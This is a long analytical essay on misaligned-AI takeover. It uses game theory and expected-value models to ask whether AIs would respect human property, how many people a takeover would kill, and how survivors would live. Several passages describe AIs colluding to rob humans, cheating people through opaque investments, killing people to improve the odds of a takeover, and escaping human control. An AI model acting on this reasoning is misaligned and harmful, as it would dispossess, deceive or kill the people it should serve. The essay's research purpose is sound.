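This can be written as a repeated game. Let G be what an AI would gain by helping to seize human property, after subtracting the cost of seizing it. Let L be what it would lose in each later year if other AIs stopped cooperating with it, and let q be the probability that robbing humans would make them stop. With δ as the discount factor again, losses that start next year are worth δL/(1 − δ) in total, so the AI respects human property if

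G < q × δL/(1 − δ)

Suppose ten equally strong AIs each own 100 units of wealth, and all humans together own 10. If the AIs rob the humans and split the proceeds, each gains 1. If they then stop trusting each other, each has to spend 0.5 a year guarding its property. With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.9, that spending has a present value of 4.5, so the robbery pays only if q, the probability that it destroys trust, is below about 22%. With δ = 0.99, it pays only if q is below about 2%. An AI with δ below two-thirds would rob people even if it knew that trust would collapse.

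The convention also protects small holdings better than large ones. If humans owned more than 45 units instead of 10, each AI would gain more than 4.5 by robbing them, and the AIs with δ = 0.9 would rob them.

In this example, L includes only waste, such as guarding, fighting and abandoned investments. It excludes property that the AIs later stole from each other, because one AI's loss would be another's gain. An AI that expected to lose more often than it won would have more to fear, so the weaker AIs would have the strongest reason to defend human property.

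Rapid growth undermines the case for taxing people, but it does less to weaken the case for respecting their property, because an AI has more to guard as it gets richer. If an AI adds 1% to its wealth by robbing people but then has to use 0.5% of its wealth each year on guarding, it will be worse off after about two years, however fast its wealth is growing.

### Giving AIs something to lose

An AI that owned nothing would have little reason to care about the precedent set by taking human property, since it would have nothing for others to steal. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They aim to prevent a war between humans and misaligned AIs that are strong enough to threaten people but not to be sure of winning.

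Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it, which can delete or retrain it at will. A misaligned AI can therefore expect to lose everything if it does nothing. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

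Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

Neither side could rely on a promise not to attack, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each round of trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 rounds, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

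Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the AI is very patient. With discounting, the total value of trade is never more than 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994 per round. If a round lasts a day, the AI would have to value next year's gains at about 80% of this year's or more. The payoffs are only illustrative, but whatever they are, no amount of trade is enough for a sufficiently impatient AI.

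Either side might also attack because it fears that the other will. If future trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, trading beats attacking only if the AI thinks humans are less than 50% likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant these rights early, while AIs are too weak to demand them. Humans would be making a real sacrifice, which would be evidence that humans meant to keep trading. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post, adds that people would lose little if the AIs were aligned, since those AIs could donate their income to the people they were aligned with.

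An AI might use its income to prepare a takeover. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private, and would heavily penalize attempts to gain power. Fines could deter an AI that owns property, since it would have something to lose.

These rights protect people only while the AI would lose something by fighting them. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. If the AI were certain to win the same war, it could expect 80%, and it would do better by letting people keep any share below 20%. But if it could win while destroying only a millionth of all resources, it would let them keep at most a millionth, unless it also gained from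 trading with them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win while losing almost nothing and had no use for trade.

Their model treats all AIs as a single player, so no AI in it can fear being the next victim of theft. But giving AIs property rights would also strengthen the precedent argument, because AIs that own things would have a reason to oppose theft. The special restrictions might weaken it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that having different laws for humans and robots would be terrible, because a clear division would give the robots an obvious place to stop applying the law.

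### A rule that protects only AIs

The AIs could agree to respect each other's property and take everything from humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, objects that AIs could coordinate with each other without including humans. If they all saw humans as a special case, robbing humans would be poor evidence about who might be robbed next, and q would be small. In the example with ten AIs, q would only have to fall below 22%.

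Whether q would be that small depends on how the AIs see themselves. "Humans" is a clear category if all the AIs are alike, but it may be less clear if there are many kinds of AI, some of them obsolete, along with uploads and people who have merged with machines. A weak AI might then suspect that the real rule was to rob anyone who couldn't fight back. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends such variety, along with trade and friendship between humans and AIs, because they make it harder to predict who would side with whom.

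Precedents matter most when AIs can't tell what the others intend. If they could inspect each other's code and confirm that they would all rob humans but never another AI, they could take human property without becoming afraid of each other. This would be difficult to arrange because each AI would have to be sure that the code it inspected was the code the others actually ran, and that their successors would keep the agreement. But humans couldn't count on it staying difficult, since AIs would have good reasons, unrelated to humans, to solve these problems.

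If Anyone Builds It also suggests that AIs might merge their minds or jointly build a single successor to avoid competing. Or one AI might make a breakthrough and dominate the others from the start. An AI more powerful than everyone else combined wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, so L would be close to zero. Even without a single ruler, three AIs that held most of the world's power between them could organise a robbery far more easily than millions could.

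Even a dominant AI might hold back from seizing everything, because it would have to delegate the job to other AIs that it might not be able to control. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* cites this argument from the economist Joshua Gans, who applies it to a paperclip-making AI. This caution about delegating would protect human property only until the AI learned to build subordinates it could trust.

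### Alaska and the Portuguese Inquisition

In many historical cases, a stronger group could have robbed a weaker one. Assadi's example of restraint is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, which would give each of their residents about $3,000, but they have never tried. One reason may be that people in other small states would worry about their own property. But affection could explain the restraint just as well, since Alaskans are fellow citizens and many have friends and relatives in other states.

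Foreigners are a harder test, because they can't vote and the law clearly distinguishes them from citizens. American courts nevertheless enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants. Few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, and Salib and Goldstein think this is because governments would lose the benefits of dealing with them. A foreign investor who expects to lose everything can invest somewhere else. People living under AI rule would have nowhere else to go, and the AIs might not benefit from dealing with them.

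Early modern Portugal shows what can happen when a powerful institution breaks the convention. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Inquisition, which investigated rich merchants suspected of secretly practising Judaism. It took everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims. Foreigners who had lent money to a Portuguese merchant couldn't recover it once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to do business with any merchant from Portugal.

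The seizures destroyed trust well beyond the group the Inquisition targeted, as the precedent argument predicts. But the damage didn't stop the seizures, since the Inquisition kept the money while the whole country lost trade. According to Emmer, the king and the nobility could do little about it. An AI that gained most of the proceeds from robbing humans and bore only a small part of the resulting loss of trust would be in the same position.

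### Living on capital

If the convention lasted, people could live on rent, dividends and interest from land, companies and bonds. Hanson describes a version of this in *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy run by "ems", uploads that work for a living. He predicts on the website of MIT IDE, a digital economy research group, that all humans would quickly have to retire, but that as a group they would be rich and rapidly get richer.

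Suppose the economy doubles every year, and people own a representative slice of it and spend 5% of their wealth each year. If the AIs reinvest everything, the economy will be about 1,000 times larger after ten years, and people will be about 600 times richer. Their share of all wealth will have fallen by 40%, but each person will be able to buy far more of anything AIs can produce in large quantities.

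Humans might not be able to buy more of what is scarce. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson gives the example of homes with a sea view, for which other people's richer descendants could outbid yours. Whether AIs would outbid humans depends on what the AIs want, since an AI with no interest in sea views wouldn't bid for one. People who already owned such a home could keep it if they could afford the taxes.

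Those taxes could be a serious problem even if they were the same for everyone. Suppose AIs control the government, tax all wealth at 10% a year, and spend the money on projects that benefit only AIs. If people's own spending were the same as before, they would have about a fifth of their original share after ten years. They would still be about 200 times richer than at the start, because the economy would have grown so much. But if growth fell below about 17% a year, their wealth would shrink.

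AIs could also cheat people without openly breaking any rule. They could sell them investments too complicated for a human to understand, or run a company that people partly own and dilute their stake by issuing new shares to themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* observes that stealing from minorities is easy when it looks like justice, and that much of what the Inquisition did must have looked that way at the time. Such theft may not frighten other AIs, especially if they are too clever to fall for the same tricks.

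Bryan Caplan, another economist, thinks the convention would also have to survive for too long. Ems could live through thousands of years of their own history in one human year. Caplan argued on Econlib in 2016 that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40%. At that rate, people would have about a 0.6% chance of keeping their property for a decade. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope rather than a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the first year or two. Caplan's calculation assumes that every generation is equally tempted. If ems never gained anything by robbing people, more generations wouldn't make it more likely, but the convention would have to hold through every change in technology and the balance of power.

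If people kept their property, the outcome might not count as an AI takeover, since Greenblatt's definition excludes power gained through honest trade. If AIs became enormously rich by legal means, but people still owned part of the economy and could win a case against an AI in court, humans would no longer be dominant but would still have some power. If AIs seized the courts and armies and then chose to honour people's title deeds, that would be a takeover, and people would own their homes only as long as the AIs enforced the deeds.

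## How safe people would be during and after a takeover

An AI's reasons for sparing people would matter most after it had taken over. It might kill people during the takeover in order to win, and its industry might kill others afterwards as a by-product. Anyone who survived both would still depend on the AI's protection, which could end years or centuries later.

### Killing to win

A slight motive to keep people alive could be enough to protect them from the AI's industry, but it would do much less to stop the AI from killing them to gain an advantage. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of what it hopes to control in order to spare people would still kill them if doing so raised its chance of winning by more than about one in a billion.

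Even a much stronger motive to spare people might not protect them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts a willingness to give up more than a thousandth of all resources as a large motive. An AI that was willing to give up exactly a thousandth, and that weighed human lives against its chances of success, would still prefer a deadly plan to one that killed no one if the deadly plan were five percentage points more likely to work. It might hold back if it instead followed a rule against killing.

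People's safety during a takeover therefore depends mainly on whether killing them would help the AI. Greenblatt points out that human coups tend to kill a small fraction of the population, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for their leaders. Commenters replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt answered that a country living off its minerals needs few of its citizens, but one critic responded that its rulers still have to avoid sanctions to sell them abroad. The critics seem right that an AI would have less use for a population than a coup leader does.

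Greenblatt's better argument is that mass killing provokes resistance. He gives the example of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which AIs gain power gradually. Killing many people early would have made the outcome less predictable and risked a stronger response. By the end, the AIs were so secure that killing people barely improved their prospects. An AI might also want to keep human allies during the transition.

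People may also give in quickly. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, which surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people. That count excludes people who died in the fighting before the surrender, but even with them, the death rate was well below one in a thousand.

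An AI that still needed human workers would have another reason for restraint. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the specialised chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and that making new ones takes skills that engineers largely learn from each other. An AI that killed those engineers, or the people who run the power grid, could not keep itself running. This dependence would protect only the people the AI needed, and only until its machines could do their work.

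Weaker AIs would have more reason to kill. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to guard against sabotage, missile strikes and rival AIs, so killing nearly everyone early would make the rest of its plan more predictable. Having many rogue AIs would add to the danger, since a single one that expected to gain from mass death could cause it. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

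However, an AI that killed for advantage might not need to kill everyone. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve its odds much compared with killing 30%. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. His team concluded that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, though not impossible. But the team studied only nuclear war, disease and climate change, and the Observatory objects that an advanced AI needn't limit itself to those. The study is also better evidence about an AI fighting for control than about one that already has it.

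### Greenblatt's estimate

In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated that a misaligned AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about 50% of people on average. He built these figures from separate guesses about each cause of death.

He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone would give it something in return. Allowing for his 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, he gets about a 70% chance that people have enough protection. He raises this a little because the AI might have a large motive or might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

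The table adds his figures for the other causes. Those for the takeover itself assume that industry doesn't cause extinction.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% |
| An AI that wants to kill or transform people | 4% | Under about 8% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that 35% of people die, so the total is

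0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He doesn't show how he reached 35%, but his other figures give a similar total. They imply that, if humanity doesn't go extinct, industry kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and an AI with hostile aims perhaps 3%. If these risks are independent, together they kill about 36% of people.

The takeover itself is therefore the largest danger in cases where humanity survives. Even if the AI were certain to protect people from its industry, Greenblatt's figures would still imply that about 30% of people die. He imagines most deaths happening within a few years of the takeover, though full extinction could take much longer.

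In a later comment under the notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something similarly bad to them, from 25% to about 35%. He also raised his estimate of the chance of something that amounts to extinction from 15% to about 25%, partly because he was unsure what should count as extinction. He didn't update his totals, but if both new figures are about expansion alone, as they seem to be, the same calculation gives a little over a 30% chance of extinction and expected deaths of around 57%.

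### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, another writer on AI risk, expects either few deaths or almost total extermination, and sees few ways for an AI to kill billions and then tolerate the rest. He thinks people would fight desperately if an AI's factories were about to kill them, for example by boiling the oceans. Either they would beat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

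Levin adds that societies can hold deaths down for a long time and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep a pandemic's death rate low until they run out of capacity, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He also compares a takeover to a plane crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around 35% or 50% of the people on board.

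The crash analogy is weak because passengers share a single aircraft, while humanity is spread over a planet. Even the Black Death left between half and two-thirds of Europe's population alive. The argument about resistance is stronger, but it depends on timing. The Dutch surrendered because they expected to live, and people who expected to die would have much less reason to stop fighting. But if the AI had already disarmed people, they might be unable to threaten it, and it would have nothing to gain by hunting them down.

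Levin also questions whether a rogue AI would behave rationally. When current models defy people, he says, they have often lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI like that might not weigh human lives against the galaxies it would lose by sparing them, and might kill people even when this badly set back its own goals. This is a serious problem for every argument that relies on how little an AI would give up by sparing us. But an AI this erratic might also find it harder to take over.

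Levin puts the chance that superintelligence causes extinction, or leaves only a tiny population in zoo-like conditions, at 29%. He gives an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include worlds with no takeover. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die, which follows from these figures if the AI never takes over in the low-death outcomes and half of people die in the middle group. He therefore thinks a takeover would most likely kill nearly everyone, though the AI might spare a few.

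Greenblatt's 35% is an average, so he and Levin could agree that a death rate of exactly 35% is unlikely. For example, if two-thirds of the takeovers that humanity survived killed 5% of people and the other third killed 95%, the average would be 35%. They mainly disagree about how often a takeover would kill most people.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die, though they say on If Anyone Builds It that their book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave them paralysed from the neck down, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider that possibility a reason to drink it. Part of their disagreement with Greenblatt is about what counts as survival. Soares doesn't count it as survival if an AI replaces humanity with an altered version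 that the AI prefers, while Greenblatt would want to know whether the people concerned would accept the change.

Much of the rest depends on how likely an AI is to have any motive to spare people. One reader of Greenblatt's notes would put this at no more than 10–15%, even including possible trades with aliens. If that estimate replaces Greenblatt's 85%, the same method gives only about a 10% chance that an AI has a slight motive to spare people and that this motive is enough to protect them from industrial expansion.

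### What these numbers are worth

All of these figures are judgements, because there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts who give a probability of doom are describing a gut feeling, and often mean different things by "doom". Christiano guessed a 22% chance of takeover and an 11% chance that most people die because of one, which implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people. He told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability of extinction, because evidence for one step towards it doesn't establish the others.

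The chance of extinction given a takeover is also easy to confuse with the overall chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the overall chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If extinction could come only from a takeover, and a quarter of takeovers caused it, a 10% chance of extinction would imply a 40% chance of takeover. If nearly every takeover caused it, the chance of takeover would be only slightly above 10%.

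Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 90% of people rather than 25%, since either would be a disaster. But if life after a takeover is worth living, a takeover that 75% of people survive preserves 7.5 times as much value for the people alive at the time as one that 10% survive.

### How protection could end later

Surviving the takeover wouldn't make people permanently safe. The Dutch surrender in 1940 stopped the bombing, but the occupiers later murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. The Observatory notes that an AI in control would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out whatever it decided to do with people.

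The AI's goals might change. It would have good reason to protect its main goals, because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the original ones. But it would have much less reason to protect a very slight concern for humans. If that concern disappeared during an upgrade, the AI would lose almost nothing by its own standards, so it might not check carefully that the concern had survived. It might also decide on reflection that the concern made no sense.

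An AI that protects people might later be replaced. It could build a more capable system and hand over control, merge with a rival, or lose a war to one. Each successor might stop protecting people, and AIs that think quickly could replace one another many times within one human lifetime.

The AI could also stop protecting people because its reason for doing so no longer applied, even if its goals stayed the same. It would no longer need human repair crews once robots could do their jobs. It would have no reason to tax people once machines could produce more with the same land. If it was keeping people to sell to aliens, it could store scans of them and let the originals die. If it spared people in case its world was a simulation, it might stop once it was sure the world was real, so Matolcsi's scheme requires it to rewrite its own code before then.

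The AI's concern for people themselves would probably outlast these other reasons for keeping them alive, and protecting them would become easier once it had moved them to safety. An AI that cared enough to slow its expansion for them would have little reason to abandon them later, unless its goals changed. The danger might therefore fall after the early years.

### What insecurity does to the value of a life

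Economists can include this danger in a model by using a *hazard rate*, the chance per year of some event, in this case losing the AI's protection. Suppose survivors have a constant flow utility u, the wellbeing they get each year. They lose protection at a hazard rate h, and what follows is worth zero, the same as death. The chance that they still have protection after t years is e^(−ht), and the model multiplies wellbeing in that year by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. Adding up all future years gives the value of a survivor's life:

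V = ∫₀^∞ u e^(−ρt) e^(−ht) dt = u/(ρ + h)

The hazard rate therefore has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The table uses a 3% discount rate, as in Growiec and Prettner's example, and assumes everyone loses protection at the same time.

| Yearly hazard h | Average years of protection | Chance it lasts 300 years | Value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% | 33u |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% | 32u |
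| 1% | 100 | 5% | 25u |
| 3% | 33 | 0.01% | 17u |
| 10% | 10 | Practically zero | 8u |

A hazard equal to the discount rate halves the value of a life. Much smaller hazards hardly reduce it, even when they make humanity's long-run survival very unlikely. At a hazard of 1% a year, a survivor's life keeps three-quarters of its value, but humanity has a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. Greenblatt would count most of those futures as extinction under his 300-year limit.

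People with a lower discount rate, who care about the distant future almost as much as the present, should worry much more about whether the AI's protection will last. At a rate of 0.1%, a life with permanent protection is worth 1,000u, and a hazard of 3% reduces that to 32u.

The formula also assumes that survivors would otherwise never die. If they aged as people do now and had 40 years left on average, ordinary deaths would add about 2.5% to the yearly hazard. A life with permanent protection would then be worth about 18u instead of 33u, and a 3% hazard of losing protection would reduce that to about 12u. Insecurity would reduce the value of a life by about a third instead of half, because people would have fewer years to lose.

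The value of a life also depends on when the danger comes. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year for the first ten years, while the AI is still building its industry, and then falls to zero. A life at the start is worth about 15u, nearly twice what it would be worth if the hazard stayed at 10% forever. If survivors were instead completely safe for 50 years and then certain to die, their lives would be worth about 26u.

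In practice, nobody would know the hazard. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI's goals are permanently stable, with no hazard, or unstable, with a hazard of 10% a year. A life would be worth 33u in the first case and 8u in the second, so its expected value is about 20u. Using the average hazard of 5% instead gives 12.5u, which is too low because it leaves out the chance that people are safe for good.

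## What survivors would have to live on

An AI that kept people safe for centuries could still leave them poor, or it could make them far richer than anyone alive today while giving up almost none of its resources. The outcome would depend largely on why it had spared them.

### Living standards and the AI's motive

Suppose an AI leaves Earth alone because it follows a rule against harming people, but takes no further interest in them. People keep their own farms, hospitals and power stations, but the AI gives them no technology or medicine. They could easily end up poorer than they are now. The takeover might have killed many of the workers who kept supply chains running, and an AI worried about rivals might confiscate advanced computer chips. If businesses had already handed most of their work to AIs, people would also suddenly lose that labour.

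An AI that taxed people would leave them enough to keep them producing. The amount would depend on how they responded to the tax. Suppose output falls in proportion to the tax rate, so a 40% tax cuts output by 40%. The AI then collects the most revenue at a rate of 50%. People produce half of what they would produce untaxed and keep half of that, so someone who used to live at 30 times subsistence now lives at 7.5 times. By the logic of *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the AI would provide healthcare only if this raised output. It would therefore have no reason to treat people too old or ill to work, unless workers produced more when they knew their parents were being looked after.

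If someone else rewards the AI for preserving humanity, people get what the deal requires, and the AI has no reason to add anything. In the scheme that Matolcsi describes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the AI could collect its full reward without curing any diseases. A carelessly worded deal could turn out much worse. A comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. A deal that asked only for humanity to continue would permit this.

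An AI that cared slightly about how people's lives went could be much more generous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that such an AI would give people fairly meagre resources but wouldn't otherwise limit their quality of life. It would have to ration matter and computing power, but not knowledge, since telling humans about a cure it had already found would use almost none of either.

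The AI would also have made its main sacrifice already by delaying its expansion, so giving people a small fraction of one star's energy would hardly matter to it. But people would benefit from this only if the AI cared about their welfare. An AI that merely wanted humans to exist might keep them in a shelter, with no economy of their own and only the goods it chose to supply.

### A billionth of the Sun's energy

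The Sun emits about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, according to the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*. A billionth of that is 3.86 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than twice all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 trillion watts. An AI that gave humanity a billionth of the Sun's output would therefore provide about 20,000 times the energy humanity uses now. Even a trillionth would be about 20 times present use.

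People couldn't use a full billionth on Earth, because nearly all of the energy would end up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* gives a simple formula for the warming:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is Earth's normal surface temperature, about 288 kelvin, and Q is the extra heat per square metre of Earth's surface. S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. A billionth of the Sun's output, spread over the whole planet, is about 757 watts per square metre. According to this formula, that much extra heat would warm Earth by more than 120 °C. Blocking all sunlight wouldn't offset this heat, because it is about three times what Earth absorbs from the Sun.

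Using about 90 times as much energy as today would warm Earth by 1 °C, and the AI could offset that by blocking about 1.4% of the sunlight. So people on a preserved Earth could have perhaps a hundred times today's energy in their homes and cities. To benefit from the rest of their energy, they would have to move off Earth or have factories in space send finished goods down to them. Uploads could use all of it, since their computers could run anywhere.

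Energy is only a rough guide to living standards. According to the Energy Institute, energy demand grew sixfold over the past 75 years while the world economy grew 14-fold, so each unit of energy now supports more than twice as much output. An AI's technology would presumably get much more out of each unit. But more energy would not create more land on Earth.

### What a poorer life is worth

Growiec and Prettner's utility formula offers one way to compare these lives. Suppose people live at 30 times subsistence before the takeover and at 5 times afterwards. They lose five-sixths of their consumption but a smaller share of their wellbeing, because the formula gives the most weight to the first things people buy. The table shows flow utility before and after the takeover, and what people would gain if their consumption instead rose 20,000-fold, in line with the energy figure above.

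| Risk aversion θ | Utility at 30 times subsistence | Utility at 5 times | Share kept after the fall | Utility after a 20,000-fold rise, compared with 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 3.40 | 1.61 | 47% | 391% |
| 1.5 | 1.64 | 1.11 | 68% | 122% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 83% | 103% |

With log utility, the AI's reason for sparing people matters a great deal, since the rich survivors are about eight times better off than the poor ones. With θ = 2, it matters much less, because someone at 30 times subsistence has 97% of the maximum utility from consumption and someone at 5 times subsistence has 80%.

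A high θ also makes people unwilling to risk death for wealth. But it implies that they lose fairly little by becoming poor, provided they live. Anyone who relies on a high θ to argue against gambling on AI should therefore accept that poor survivors would keep most of what the gamble put at risk, at least in terms of consumption.

These percentages depend on the formula's zero point, which is bare subsistence. If life were instead worth living only above twice subsistence, the fall from 30 to 5 would leave people with 34% of their utility under log utility, 50% with θ = 1.5 and 64% with θ = 2. If it were worth living only above 5 times subsistence, the survivors would have zero utility for any θ. The lesson about curvature therefore holds only for survivors comfortably above the point where life becomes worth living.

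### Missing goods

A generous AI might also provide the wrong things. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the AI tries to give people what they need but overlooks some of their needs. The scenario divides consumption into C₁, which the AI takes into account, and C₂, which it doesn't. Because providing C₂ uses resources that could produce more C₁, the AI cuts C₂ to the minimum. If C₂ is something like fresh water, oxygen or a particular nutrient, people die despite having plenty of everything else.

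Survivors might live well for a long time at first. If the AI cannot separate the goods it counts from the goods it doesn't, people go on getting both. An AI that counted only calories, for example, would supply vitamins too as long as it was growing ordinary food. The danger would come when it invented a food that took fewer resources to make and had the calories without the vitamins.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result. In their model, people value many goods that compete for limited resources, and an AI's objective includes only some of them. If the AI's changes to the world eventually settle down, every good left out of its objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could give up a little more of that good to get more of one that its objective includes.

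"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers want advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and a healthy community, but the system optimizes for only the first two. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Survivors' welfare could follow the same pattern, so early prosperity would be little evidence of how they would fare later.

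Growiec and Prettner's formula doesn't quite capture why this is deadly. It treats consumption as a sum, C₁ + C₂, so extra food can make up for missing oxygen. People die in the scenario only because Growiec and Prettner separately assume that they need some minimum of C₂. Without that minimum, people would survive the same mistake, but they might have huge houses and no dental care.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can still benefit from such an AI if they keep updating its objective as goods run short. Survivors couldn't force the AI to accept updates, but an AI that cared even slightly about what they wanted might respond to complaints. That would be fast enough for a missing vitamin, which takes weeks or months to make people ill, but not for a lack of oxygen, which kills within minutes. An AI that left Earth alone would avoid the problem because it wouldn't interfere with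 people's supplies.

### If the AI stops working

People who live on what an AI provides also have to worry that it will stop working. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the AI might modify itself to receive unlimited reward without earning it, or switch itself off because it expects its future to go badly by its own standards. By then, people wouldn't understand its technology, and it would have replaced their machines with robotic factories that they couldn't operate or repair. They would have to rebuild with their own labour, possibly from a primitive level and during violent conflict.

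Survivors whom the AI had kept in luxury for generations would be in the most danger, because they might have none of the farmers, nurses and electricians that people it had left alone would still have.

The utility formula shows how much wealth would make up for this. Suppose one group lives at 30 times subsistence and looks after itself, while another lives at 1,000 times subsistence but will die if the AI stops. With a 3% discount rate, and ignoring all other causes of death, the richer life is worth more only if the yearly chance of a breakdown is below about 3.1% under log utility. With θ = 1.5, the limit is about 0.55%. With θ = 2, it is 0.1%, which means people would give up a 33-fold increase in consumption to avoid a breakdown expected once in a thousand years.

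A kind AI could reduce the danger by encouraging people to keep practical skills and simple machines. But it would have to anticipate its own failure, and people would have to spend time learning to do things the AI already did better.

### Health and lifespan

Consumption per year doesn't measure how long people live. The Energy Institute notes that average life expectancy rose from 47 to 74 over 75 years while the economy grew 14-fold, so health and wealth have recently improved together. Under an AI they might not, because it could give medicine to people it otherwise kept poor, or supply every luxury and let people age as they do now.

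Medicine could easily matter more than consumption. At a 3% discount rate, the remaining life of someone with an average of 40 years left is worth about 18 times their yearly utility. If the AI lowered everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, as in Bostrom's optimistic case, that value would rise by 79%, to about 33 times yearly utility. With θ = 2, no amount of extra consumption could add more than about 3%.

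If the survivors in the earlier example, who fall from 30 to 5 times subsistence, also get this medicine, they have 85% of their previous lifetime value under log utility, 121% with θ = 1.5, and 148% with θ = 2. If they instead lost modern medicine and had only 20 years left on average, they would keep 46% with θ = 1.5. An AI could supply the medicine more easily than the wealth, since what people lack to make it is mostly knowledge.

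### Inequality among survivors

Survivors who average 5 times subsistence could live very different lives. Suppose half live at 9 times subsistence and the other half at bare subsistence. With θ = 2, survivors as a whole keep only 46% of the utility that people had at 30 times subsistence, compared with 83% if everyone lives at 5 times. When θ is high, moderate poverty reduces utility only slightly, but inequality that leaves many people at subsistence reduces it a lot.

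Growiec and Prettner leave inequality out of their calculations, and they acknowledge that this understates the harm a misaligned AI could do. They add that many people could do badly even under an AI whose aims matched humanity's in principle, because there are several ways to add up welfare. An AI that maximized the welfare of the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same. One that maximized average welfare might keep the population small, by birth control or by killing.

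An AI that cared about total welfare would create as many people as possible and keep them all fairly poor. Under their formula, if a fixed budget can support either a few rich people or many poor ones, total utility is highest when each person lives at about 2.7 times subsistence with log utility, or at twice subsistence with θ = 2. This level doesn't depend on the size of the budget. An AI that gave humans a billionth of the Sun's output would use it to support people who were each poorer than the survivors in the 30-to-5 example.

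If survivors lived on income from property they had kept, their starting wealth could permanently fix their place in society. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that once AI can replace human workers, people will find it much harder to rise far above where they began, and existing differences in power may become fixed. The essay doesn't predict that this will leave people in material want. If AI produced enough wealth, a few rich people who cared about foreigners might be able to end poverty worldwide. Everyone could then live comfortably in a society where ambition made no difference.

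### Status relative to the AI

The utility formula also assumes that people care only about what they themselves have. In practice they compare themselves with others, and no survivor could have as much as the AI. Someone with a whole town's energy supply would still belong to a species that held a billionth of one star's output while the AI held the rest.

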